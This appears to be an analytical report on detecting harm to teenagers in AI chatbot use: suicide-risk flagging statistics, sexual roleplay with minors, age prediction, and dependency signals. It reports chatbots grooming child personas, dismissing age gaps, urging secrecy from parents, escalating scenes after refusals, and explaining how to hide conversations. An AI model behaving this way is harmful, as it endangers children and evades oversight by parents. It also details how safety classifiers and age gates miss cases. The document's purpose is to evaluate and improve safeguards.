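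OpenAI's tests have since become more realistic. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced self-harm tests that use simulated multi-turn conversations, and said it would investigate differences between the test results and those in live use. With the safety summaries of May 2026, it reported 50% better performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 39% better when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

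The system that Areias and colleagues tested was not significantly less accurate in longer conversations. But their longest group included all conversations of 19 turns or more, while Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly came to exchange more than 650 messages a day. Nobody has published a comparable detection test on conversations of that length.

### Do safety systems have a category for a user in danger?

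A classifier can report only the categories its designers gave it. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety systems, policies and tests. Of the 144 categories with definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe what a chatbot writes, 25 describe what a user is trying to do, and only 15 describe the user's own condition or an effect on the user.

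Ten of those 15 concern harm from the chatbot, such as emotional dependency. Two concern privacy, and two don't specify where the harm comes from. Only one concerns harm that users may do to themselves. It is OpenAI's category for messages in which the speaker is self-harming or intends to self-harm. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

Egal and Taskin's count depends partly on how they read the definitions. NVIDIA's category for suicide and self-harm includes "expressions of self-harm intent", but they counted it as describing a chatbot's output. A classifier might also give a user's message a high score even if its definition was written with chatbots in mind. The audit is therefore better evidence of what companies and researchers set out to measure than of what their software can recognise. The omission it found still matters, because a company with no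 category for a child's disclosure of abuse will have no count of such disclosures and no error rate for them.

Egal and Taskin tried five short scripts on six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The scripts concerned possible abuse or distress at home, not suicide, but two resemble problems a suicide monitor would face. In one, a child asks whether being hit by someone who has been drinking "counts", then tells the chatbot to forget it. Three chatbots still treated the first message as serious, while three accepted the retraction. In another, a child mentions trouble with her mother's boyfriend while asking for homework help. Five chatbots offered brief sympathy, the sixth ignored the remark, and none asked whether she was safe.

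None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading question that guidance on interviewing children recommends. The chatbots did best when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. All six named the harm and suggested help, although Perplexity also explained how to hide the conversations.

This is a very small test. Each chatbot answered each script once, and chatbots often answer the same message differently on another attempt. The two researchers wrote the scripts and scored the replies themselves. They initially agreed on 24 of the 30 scores. All six disagreements concerned the script about the friend, so every high score for that script was in dispute until they discussed it. They also examined only visible replies, so they couldn't tell whether a company's software had flagged any of the conversations. The results justify a larger test, but they can't show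 how often any of the six products fails.

### How many flags would be correct?

Suppose a company monitors 10 million users and 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, are at risk. The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* and covers users of all ages, so the share among teenagers could be higher or lower.

A detector with 95% recall would find 14,250 of the 15,000 users at risk and miss 750. If its specificity were 99%, it would also flag 1% of the other 9,985,000 users, or 99,850 people. Only about 12% of the 114,100 flagged users would be at risk, despite the detector's high recall and specificity.

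Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut false flags to 9,985 and increase precision to about 59%. If twice as many teenagers were at risk, the original detector's precision would still be only about 22%.

A specificity of 99% per user is also harder to achieve than 99% per message. If a user sends 500 messages and a single flag raises an alarm, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 50,000. The requirement would be somewhat looser in practice, because mistakes cluster among people who write horror stories or quote sad songs. Even so, a moderation tool's accuracy on single messages is a poor guide to how well it would work as an alarm.

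The Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues is a rare test of detection software on real conversations. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing what the software had concluded, and found six that involved suicide or self-injury. The audit's language model flagged 11 conversations, including all six, so its precision was 55%. With only six cases, its recall could be as low as 54%, given the margin of error. Its specificity was 99.2%, close to that of the first detector in the example. Its precision was much higher than that detector's because 1% of the conversations were true cases, about seven times the assumed rate among general users. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, its precision would fall to about 15%. The sample also came from users of a mental health app who had agreed to share their data for research, so the error rates may not apply to teenagers using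 ChatGPT for homework.

False alarms take up reviewers' time, which affects how many true cases a company finds. In the audit's first round, clinicians read every conversation that the safety classifier had missed but the model had flagged in at least one of four attempts. Of these 276 conversations, 231 involved neither suicide nor self-injury. The clinicians could not keep up, so in the second round they read only conversations that the model had flagged at least three times. Of these 68 conversations, 33 were false alarms.

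Requiring a second kind of evidence can also raise precision. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the correctly flagged users have also mentioned a plan, compared with one in twenty of those flagged by mistake. If a company acted only when both signals appeared, it would miss half of the users it had correctly flagged but avoid acting on 19 in 20 of those flagged by mistake.

| Rule | At-risk users flagged | Other users flagged | At-risk users missed | Precision |
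|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 99% specificity | 14,250 | 99,850 | 750 | 12% |
| 95% recall, 99.9% specificity | 14,250 | 9,985 | 750 | 59% |
| First detector, plus a stated plan | 7,125 | About 4,990 | 7,875 | 59% |

Flagging only people with a suicide plan gives the same precision as the much better detector but misses more than half of the people at risk. A company would do better to have reviewers read the flags that involve a plan first, and to use a less intrusive response, such as showing a helpline number, for the rest.

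## Can sexual roleplay with a minor be recognised without proof of age?

In most sexualized roleplay, whether there is harm to detect depends on the user's age, because a love scene that is lawful fiction for an adult can harm a 14-year-old. A monitor can detect self-harm without considering the user's age until a response is needed.

A monitor without identity data can look for roleplay that is wrong whatever the user's age, and fairly simple checks would cover much of that task. It can also estimate the user's age from the conversations. OpenAI has tried this since January 2026, but when outside testers posed as 13-year-olds on accounts registered to adults, OpenAI kept treating the accounts as adult.

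### Signals that need no age

The clearest of these signals is that the chatbot introduces sexual content unasked. A program can check for this by recording which side first made the scene romantic and which first made it sexual. If a user asks for a detective story and the detective propositions her six messages later, the chatbot is at fault whatever her age. The check needs only level 1 access, but it has to cover the whole chat because a single reply doesn't show who started it.

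A chatbot may also continue a scene after the user refuses. The user writes "stop", changes the subject or has her character leave the room, and the next reply returns to the scene. These refusals can be hard to judge in fiction because a character's reluctance can be part of the plot. Ignoring a refusal made outside the story is better evidence of harm, because the user is speaking for herself. Many people who roleplay put such remarks in brackets, as in "(can we not do this)".

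A third signal is a sexual scene in which the chatbot plays a character presented as a child. A company can prohibit such scenes for everyone, so the monitor doesn't need to know who the user is. The monitor can check the character's description and opening message before anyone starts a chat.

Knowing what people build on Character.AI helps to estimate how often these situations arise. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) collected user-written descriptions of 5.76 million characters and analysed 2,468 of them, made up of the 1,468 most popular in English and a random sample of 1,000. It also studied 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss the app.

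| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, from a spouse to a secret crush | 63% | 51% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school or similar setting | 20% | 14% |
| A stated age for at least one character | 23% | 16% |

A monitor that flagged every romantic character would flag more than half of the characters on Character.AI. Menace and unequal power are also too common to serve as signals by themselves.

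The last row shows that most descriptions don't give an age, which is a problem for any check on a character's age. Among the popular characters with a stated age, 21% of descriptions included someone aged 13 to 17 and 4% someone under 13. Roughly one in twenty of all popular characters therefore has a stated teenage age. Most of these may be harmless, since a story with a 16-year-old character need not involve romance, but the researchers also found descriptions that set up intimacy between an adult and a minor, such as a teacher and a pupil. A program that searched only for numbers would miss characters whose age is implied by details such as a school uniform or a bedtime.

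Character.AI screened character descriptions for certain words, but Kieserman and colleagues still found a character described as a paedophile. They reported it to the company, which had not removed it several months later.

On Reddit, some users complained that chatbots turned sexual without being asked, including in stories about parents and children. Far more complained that filters interrupted scenes they wanted. The users' ages are unknown, and people who post about an app are not typical of its users. But the complaints support checking who started a scene, since the same reply can be welcome in one chat and distressing in another. The study can't show how often chatbots misbehave, because the descriptions show what creators wanted, not what the chatbots wrote.

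For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a roleplay platform modelled on Character.AI, with 500 characters based on popular ones from the app. They interviewed 16 users of such products, then followed 102 people for 14 days. The participants chatted during the first seven days and produced 17,305 pairs of messages and replies, about 170 each. Among those who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety, risky content varied more in when it appeared and how long it lasted, so a monitor that sampled only the first few minutes of each chat could easily miss it.

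Deng and colleagues recommend basing protections on vulnerability as well as age, which is another reason to use signals that work for everyone. However, they studied only adults and excluded people with serious mental health conditions, so their results may not apply to a lonely 14-year-old.

Signals that don't depend on age also miss what may be the most common case, in which a curious teenager starts a romance with an adult character and never objects. The chatbot introduces nothing itself and ignores no refusal, so the scene is harmful only because of her age.

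### What a test with child accounts found

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a 2025 test of what Character.AI's chatbots would write to children, which the advocacy group ran with Heat Initiative, another child-safety organisation. Adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 and registered an account for each. Four accounts were registered with the child's supposed age, but the 12-year-old's was registered as 13, the app's minimum at the time.

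For each child they chose ten characters that might appeal to someone of that age and already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. Then they talked for 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 characters that had asked questions and contributed their own ideas.

In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies. Of these, 296 involved grooming and sexual exploitation, about one every ten minutes. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as claiming to be human or demanding more of the child's time. The other 200 concerned violence and self-harm (98), mental health (58) and racism or hate speech (44).

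These figures are good evidence that the app allowed such conversations with accounts it had registered as children's, but much weaker evidence of how often real children had them. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, they dropped the least responsive characters, and a long scene could add many replies to the total. The researchers also didn't run the same conversations from adult accounts, so the test can't show whether the chatbots behaved differently with children.

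The transcripts matter more for detection than the totals. The company had the child's age from both the account and the chat. It also had evidence of sexual content. In at least three of the conversations that ParentsTogether Action describes, the app's own filter blocked a chatbot's message as a scene became sexual. A monitor needed only to combine these facts to recognise the sexual roleplay, but the filter removed one message and the relationship continued. In one case the chatbot then pressed the 12-year-old persona to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private.

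A company that blocks a message and then discards the flag loses useful information. One block may be a mistake, but several in the same chat, or one followed by an attempt to get around the filter, suggest that the chatbot keeps returning to the same material. Counting blocks requires level 1 access and works for accounts of any age.

Several chatbots also acknowledged the child's age and then dismissed it. A character aged 21 told the 12-year-old persona that "age is just a number". Others suggested hiding the relationship from parents. These replies are unusually strong bot-side signals because they refer to the user's youth. A classifier could flag romantic replies that dismiss an age gap, and it would not need account data to do so.

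Character.AI's app could also suppress evidence a monitor needs. When a chatbot presented as a therapist asked the 13-year-old persona her age, the app blocked the tester from typing "13". The company may have meant to stop children from sharing personal details, but the block kept the age out of the conversation. A monitor should check what users try to send as well as what the app lets through.

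ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so other researchers could run classifiers on them and measure how many of the 296 replies each classifier catches. That would test recall on one kind of conversation. To test precision, they would also need ordinary romantic fiction by adults.

The test took place before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Children who register with their real age should no longer be able to have these conversations, but those who claim to be adults may still have them. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found that age gates on companion apps, and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, were easy to get around. Ending the chats therefore made it more important to know which accounts registered as adult belong to children.

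### Signs of age in a conversation

Teenagers reveal their age without intending to. A user who asks for help with eighth-grade algebra, complains that her mother takes her phone away at 10 p.m. and wonders how to get a lift to practice is probably a teenager, although none of these remarks proves it.

| Cue | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A stated age, such as "I'm 14" | A character's age, a joke, or a younger sibling at the keyboard |
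| A school year | A teacher, a parent, or a story set in a school |
| Homework | A tutor, a parent, or an adult taking a course |
| Parents' rules about phones, bedtimes or going out | An adult who lives with parents or carers |
| Activity that stops during school hours | A teacher, or anyone with a daytime job |

Weak cues are more useful in combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of the accounts registered to adults really belong to minors, which gives odds of 3 to 97 that an account is a minor's. If minors are six times as likely as adults to mention algebra homework, the odds for an account that mentions it are 18 to 97, a probability of 16%. If minors are also 15 times as likely to complain that a parent took their phone, the odds for an account with both cues are 270 to 97, or 74%.

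That calculation assumes that the two cues are independent among adults and among minors. In practice they tend to occur together. A 19-year-old who lives at home and is retaking maths would produce both, so the true probability is lower than 74%. A company would have to measure how often the cues occur together in accounts whose users' ages it knows.

Software that reads whole sentences should usually distinguish a teacher who writes "My ninth graders hate this book" from a student who writes "I hate this book, ninth grade is the worst", but a list of school words would not, because both sentences mention ninth grade.

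Kieserman and colleagues made the same kind of inference when they concluded that many Character.AI users were probably young. They based this on the school settings, the young characters, and Reddit posts about missed classes and homework. The conclusion is reasonable for a large group, but such evidence would be a poor basis for judging the age of a single user, and the researchers did not try to do so.

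### The user's age or the character's?

Roleplay can produce misleading cues about age. About a fifth of the popular characters come with a school or similar setting, so an adult can mention a maths test, a curfew and a locker as part of the plot. Some character descriptions cast the user as a pupil before the user types anything. Roleplay can also hide a teenager's age, as when a 14-year-old plays a queen or a spaceship captain and writes nothing that sounds like school. Some teenagers do write as other people, as Sewell Setzer did with several personas.

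A monitor estimating a user's age should ignore what the chatbot says about anyone's age, because those statements are unreliable. In the ParentsTogether Action test, a character who was supposed to be 18 was told that the user was 14 and replied that they were a year apart. Another character lost track of being an adult until the tester reminded it.

One way to distinguish the user from the character is to look for details that stay the same when the character changes. A user might play a 300-year-old vampire on Monday, a duchess on Wednesday and a high school student on Friday. The student's homework is little evidence of the user's age, because it may be part of the story. But if the user interrupts all three stories to say that her mum is calling her for dinner, she is probably talking about her own life. This comparison requires level 2 access. At level 1, the best evidence is a remark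 in brackets or a plain question about schoolwork in the middle of a story.

A company often doesn't need to establish a user's real age before acting on a sexual scene. If someone writes "I'm 14" during one, either the user is 14 or an adult is playing a 14-year-old, and the company can stop the scene in both cases. The monitor should flag the conversation without recording the user as a minor on that evidence alone.

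The remaining case is a scene in which every character is an adult but the user is a child. Nothing in the story shows that the user is a child, so a monitor can detect this case only by using the rest of the account. Age prediction is most useful in this case.

### How OpenAI predicts age

In 2025, new ChatGPT users only had to enter a birthdate that made them at least 13, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began adding age prediction as a second check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists its inputs as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics users discuss.

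The trade publication Biometric Update calls this age inference in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*. The name fits because this level 3 monitor doesn't examine a face or a document. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each input carries or whether the system considers spelling and vocabulary.

If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings, which restrict sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, among other things. The estimate can change, so an account may lose the adult version after having it for months. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the same settings apply to users who say they are 13 to 17.

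*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* commits OpenAI to giving users the under-18 version if their age is in doubt, and OpenAI's January announcement repeats this for cases of incomplete information. Taken literally, this would put every new account in the under-18 version, because a new account has no history. OpenAI must therefore tolerate some uncertainty, but it hasn't explained how much.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photograph of a government identity document, or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions in ChatGPT and stops predicting that user's age.

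OpenAI gives no error rate for the system in its announcements or on its help page, where it concedes only that the system "is not perfect". On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed how well the system detects teenagers who give false ages as an open question. Adults have also complained of getting stuck in the teenage version, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, but their complaints can't show how many others the system judged correctly.

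A single accuracy figure would not show how well OpenAI's age prediction protects minors. Any predictor will make many of its mistakes around the 18th birthday, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class ask about the same essays at the same hours. Missing a 13-year-old is much worse than missing a 17-year-old, so OpenAI would need to publish its recall separately for each year of age. It would need to count only minors who had registered as adults, since those who gave their real age don't depend on the prediction. It would also need to publish the share of adults it places in the teenage version.

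### Adult accounts that stayed adult

The most direct outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, they started more than 160 chats during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school coursework and needing their parents to drive them. They also said outright that they were 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that the testers sent 982 prompts.

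None of the accounts moved to the teenage version. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but this triggered no extra safeguards, feature limits or requests to verify age. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see such an acknowledgement may assume the protections are on.

OpenAI classifies accounts, so the test had a small sample of several accounts, however many prompts each one sent. If there were five, the result would still be compatible with a system that catches as many as 45% of such accounts in their first week, since that system would miss all five about one time in twenty. The test rules out a reliable detector, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate.

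Several explanations would fit the result:

- The predictor may need more than a week, as two of its inputs are the account's age and patterns of use over time.
- "Stated age" may mean only the age given at registration, in which case a plain "I'm 13" in a chat would count for little or nothing.
- The testers may not have behaved like teenagers. Averaging about 140 prompts a day between them, they could have produced a pattern that the system doesn't associate with a child.
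- OpenAI may not have been running the prediction on these accounts. Common Sense Media asks the company to clarify which accounts it covers.

The second possibility is the most troubling and also the easiest to fix. A direct statement of age is the strongest cue in a conversation, and ChatGPT evidently understood it. A separate program could have found it at level 1, without using the time of day to predict age. OpenAI has reason to be careful, because users do say "I'm 13" in stories and jokes, but these testers backed up the statement with a week of consistent detail, which makes a story unlikely.

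The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule of defaulting to caution when a user's age is in doubt. There is strong reason to doubt the stated age of a user who has a week-old account, claims to be 19 and repeatedly describes middle school. Either the system was wrongly confident that the users were adults, or OpenAI applies the rule less widely than its wording suggests.

The topics that Common Sense Media lists for this test don't include roleplay, so the test doesn't show that ChatGPT would have joined in sexual roleplay with these users. A chatbot that has read "I'm 13" may refuse within that conversation even when the account has adult settings, but it would refuse less reliably if the next chat started without that sentence.

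ChatGPT did much better on accounts that were already in the teenage version. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in Common Sense Media's tests, both before and after the August launch. However, it missed roleplay that implied a relationship without naming it. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but took the role of a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" A classifier trained on explicit words would make the same mistake. To catch such roleplay, the software would have to identify the relationship the two speakers are acting out.

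For ChatGPT, recognising explicit sexual roleplay seems to be easier than getting the right accounts into the version that refuses it. OpenAI's earlier parental controls had a similar weakness. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), a November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute found problems with age checks and delayed enforcement on a simulated teenager's account, though that was before age prediction existed.

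### Who bears the mistakes

Every age predictor that is adjusted to miss fewer minors will mistake more adults for minors. The table uses invented figures for 10 million accounts registered to adults, of which 3%, or 300,000, belong to minors.

| Setting | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults misjudged | Share of flagged accounts that are minors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 90% recall, 90% specificity | 270,000 | 30,000 | 970,000 | 22% |
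| Middle: 80% recall, 95% specificity | 240,000 | 60,000 | 485,000 | 33% |
| Lenient: 50% recall, 99% specificity | 150,000 | 150,000 | 97,000 | 61% |

On the cautious setting, nearly four out of five users whom the system treats as teenagers would be adults. Missing a teenager is still the more serious mistake, because a missed 13-year-old gets the adult version and has no reason to complain, while a misjudged adult loses only some kinds of content and can appeal. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had announced that adults would get access to some previously restricted material, which could make missing a teenager more harmful and strengthen the case for a cautious setting.

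Some groups of adults may also be mistaken for minors more often than others. An adult with an intellectual disability may match several of the cues for a child by living with parents, following house rules and asking for simple explanations. An adult learning English may do so by writing short sentences and asking for help with grammar exercises. Much teenage internet slang comes from African American English, so a classifier that relied on slang could mistake Black adults for teenagers.

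These are predictions about how such systems could fail, and OpenAI's help page doesn't break down its results by group. A system that uses topics and hours should be less sensitive to dialect than one that analyses spelling, but it would still misclassify an adult who studies at home and follows a carer's timetable. OpenAI could measure these errors by recruiting adults and teenagers from each group, confirming their ages with their consent, and comparing the error rates. If specificity were 95% overall but 85% for adults with intellectual disabilities, they would be three times as likely as adults overall to have to appeal.

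Adults misjudged as minors appeal by sending a face scan or an identity document to Persona, although the system was designed to avoid such checks. In the middle row of the table, more than 240,000 people would do so if half of the misjudged adults appealed. The help page also offers verification as the way for adults who object to age prediction itself to switch it off. OpenAI has acknowledged that asking adults for ID is a privacy compromise, but considers it worthwhile.

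Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives either. OpenAI does receive an estimated age or a date of birth, which is identity data. For adults, confirmation that they are at least 18 would be enough. The exact date is useful mainly for teenagers whose accounts should change when they turn 18, so OpenAI could keep it only for them.

A company could reduce the number of appeals further by using its age estimate only where age matters. Suppose one in ten of the accounts in the middle row ever starts a romantic roleplay. If the system waited until then to act on its estimate, it would restrict 48,500 adults instead of 485,000, and it would still cover the 24,000 recognised minors who tried to start one. The proportion of mistakes would be the same, but the other misjudged adults would never be restricted or have a reason to show anyone their face. Another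 6,000 minors who tried would have been missed by the estimate and would still depend on the signals that need no age.

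## How does dependency show in conversations and patterns of use?

Dependency can harm users of any age, so a monitor can look for it without first identifying which users are teenagers. It is harder to distinguish dependency from heavy use, such as a Sunday spent on a history project.

### Heavy use and dependency

Surveys mostly measure how often teenagers use chatbots. In the Pew survey, 16% of US teenagers used them several times a day or almost constantly, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. We can't tell from this figure whether they had tried to cut down or what they gave up to use chatbots.

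Researchers who study behavioural addiction ask about those things. A common framework has six components:

- salience, when an activity dominates someone's thoughts
- mood modification, when they use it to feel better
- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they are distressed without it
- conflict, when it competes with the rest of their life or with their own wish to do less
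- relapse, when they quit and then return

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to teenagers' Reddit posts about Character.AI. It also cites other scholars' warning that frequent use is not addiction unless it causes distress or gets in the way of daily life.

Salience, mood modification and tolerance are weak evidence by themselves. A teenager who has just taken up the guitar may think about it all day, feel better for playing and play more every month. Withdrawal, conflict and relapse are better evidence of dependency, because they show that the user can't easily cut down or is losing something by continuing.

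### What teenagers say about their own use

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues searched a Reddit forum about Character.AI for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out posts whose writers gave their age as 13 to 17 or included details that strongly implied it. To check the model, one researcher separately labelled 100 posts. Agreement between the researcher and the model was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a further check by hand, 318 posts by 291 users remained. One researcher coded them all and discussed the decisions with the team.

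The table shows the main results. One post could receive several codes.

| Component | What teenagers described (number of posts) | What a monitor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop (60); putting the app before everything else (40) | Complaints about their own use; mentions of missed sleep or homework |
| Salience | Attachment to a character (43); constant thoughts of the app or urges to return (30) | Many separate visits in a day |
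| Withdrawal | Distress at updates or removed features (22); thinking about characters after quitting (5) | Fear of losing access, but nothing while the user is away |
| Tolerance | Casual use that became serious (13); growing use (5) | Rising hours over several weeks |
| Relapse | Quitting and coming back (15) | An announced farewell, a gap and a return |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better (13) | Visits that begin with bad news |

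Teenagers who said why they started using the app mentioned emotional needs more often than fun. Thirty-nine posts described the app as a way to cope and 24 mentioned loneliness, while ten mentioned creativity and eight mentioned boredom. In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less after making friends, beginning a relationship or getting busy with other things. In 17, they had left because the app's filters had become too strict.

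A larger study followed in September 2026. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, including discussions of ChatGPT and Replika as well as Character.AI. The researchers again used GPT-4o mini to infer age. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right 95% of the time when it identified a teenager (precision), but it found only 74% of the teenagers (recall). The model also extracted quotations, and a check against the original posts removed any that weren't word for word, leaving 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped these by similarity, and two researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics under seven themes.

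The most common theme, in 1,730 posts, was problems caused by dependence, such as guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork, too much screen time and loss of control. Another 844 posts concerned effects on relationships and wellbeing, including distress when a service was unavailable. One user described having a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Good grades therefore don't rule out dependency. Some users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial.

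Neither study can show how common dependency is, because the researchers searched for posts about it, and the people who wrote them had noticed a problem and chosen to discuss it in public. A teenager who sees nothing wrong with talking to a character until 4 a.m. is unlikely to appear in either sample. Relapse may also be undercounted. Fifteen posts mention it, but the writers of the other 303 may have relapsed without saying so.

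The posts also describe conversations without reproducing them. One teenager wrote on Reddit about no longer answering a friend, but we can't tell whether the teenager ever told the chatbot. Testing the signals in the table would require the chat logs and an independent measure of whether each user was dependent, such as an interview. The studies are better evidence of what to monitor for than of how often a monitor would be right.

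### Hours, nights and misleading averages

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News (2026). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens* adds that the data cover about two months. It also reports that OpenAI compared them with the five hours a day that teenagers spend on social media, although social media is a whole category of products and ChatGPT is only one.

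A few teenagers could use ChatGPT very heavily without raising the average much. Suppose that 985 of every 1,000 teenagers used it for 11 minutes a day and the other 15 used it for 3.7 hours, as Adam Raine allegedly did. The average would be 14.2 minutes. If those 15 doubled their use, the average would rise by only about three minutes, and a company tracking it could easily attribute the increase to exam season.

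"Fewer than 2%" could still be a large number of people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that nearly 1.2 million teenagers used one of ChatGPT's study tools in a single week. One per cent of that group would be about 12,000 teenagers. It is unclear from the press reports whether the 2% had one such session in two months or had them regularly. One long session may be for a last-minute essay, whereas three a week would take up much of a teenager's free time. A limit based on unbroken hours would also miss someone who talks to ChatGPT for 40 minutes at a time, eight times a day.

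More than 80% of the teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one learning-related request, according to InfoCom. This is a good reason not to treat a long session as dependency. But one request is very little for a three-hour session, and Adam Raine used ChatGPT for homework too. The share of messages in those sessions that concerned schoolwork would be more informative.

The time of day when a teenager uses a chatbot is more informative than how long they use it. In a study of US children and teenagers published in *JAMA Network Open*, use of generative AI apps at night averaged 0.56 minutes, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). The median for the whole day was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, but the heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes. An hour of chatting every night would therefore be very unusual at that age. An hour every afternoon would be too, since use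 after school averaged 1.24 minutes, but an hour at night is more likely to cut into the user's sleep.

A monitor can also estimate lost sleep from timestamps. The longest gap between messages each night is the most unbroken sleep the user could have had. If that gap shrinks from nine hours in September to five in November, the user is now getting at most five hours of unbroken sleep. This holds only if one person uses the account. A long gap doesn't rule out lost sleep, because the user may be awake for part of it. The comparison requires level 2 access but not the text of any message.

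Returning within minutes is a weaker signal. One teenager in the 318-post study couldn't stay off the site for more than an hour, and others checked it throughout the day. But neither Reddit study measured the time between visits, and a student working through algebra problems would also return every few minutes. Returning is more worrying when the user has just tried to leave, or has tried to quit for longer. Some teenagers repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it, often when they felt low. A monitor could detect that pattern if the user kept the same account, but not if they opened a new one each time, as Sewell Setzer once did.

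### What heavy users write

Timing can show that a user is losing sleep, but a monitor has to examine the messages to find out why. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested how far software could do this without people reading the chats. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), they ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The software stored only the labels, linked to internal user identifiers so that the researchers could follow changes over time. This method is close to level 2 monitoring.

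Their classifiers worked in two stages. First, a language model checked a conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If it detected any of these, up to 20 narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviours. Twelve covered the user's messages, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Six covered the chatbot's messages, such as using pet names or asking personal questions, and two covered an exchange between them. Most conversations had little emotional content, so the first stage saved a great deal of computing.

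The researchers compared a random group of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The classifiers generally found more emotional signs among the power users, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of them. The groups differed much less in a survey, where power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. Heavy users are therefore more likely to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, but most don't seem to.

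OpenAI could not safely have used these classifiers to flag individuals. The researchers checked each one against only a small set of examples, and regarded the results as describing overall patterns, not any one conversation precisely. They also noted that the version that scored messages one at a time labelled a whole conversation as positive if any single message was positive. This makes people who write a lot look more dependent than they are.

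The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and assigned each person to text or one of two voices and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at separation from it) and problematic use (excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences).

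People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher for both dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of time, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused the dependence. People who were becoming dependent for other reasons may have spent more time with the chatbot.

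Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, dependence rose more steeply with time when they discussed impersonal subjects than when they chose their own. So a monitor that looked only for sad or affectionate messages could miss someone who relies on a chatbot for every small decision. Perhaps people who constantly use chatbots for practical tasks lose confidence in doing them alone, but the trial didn't test this.

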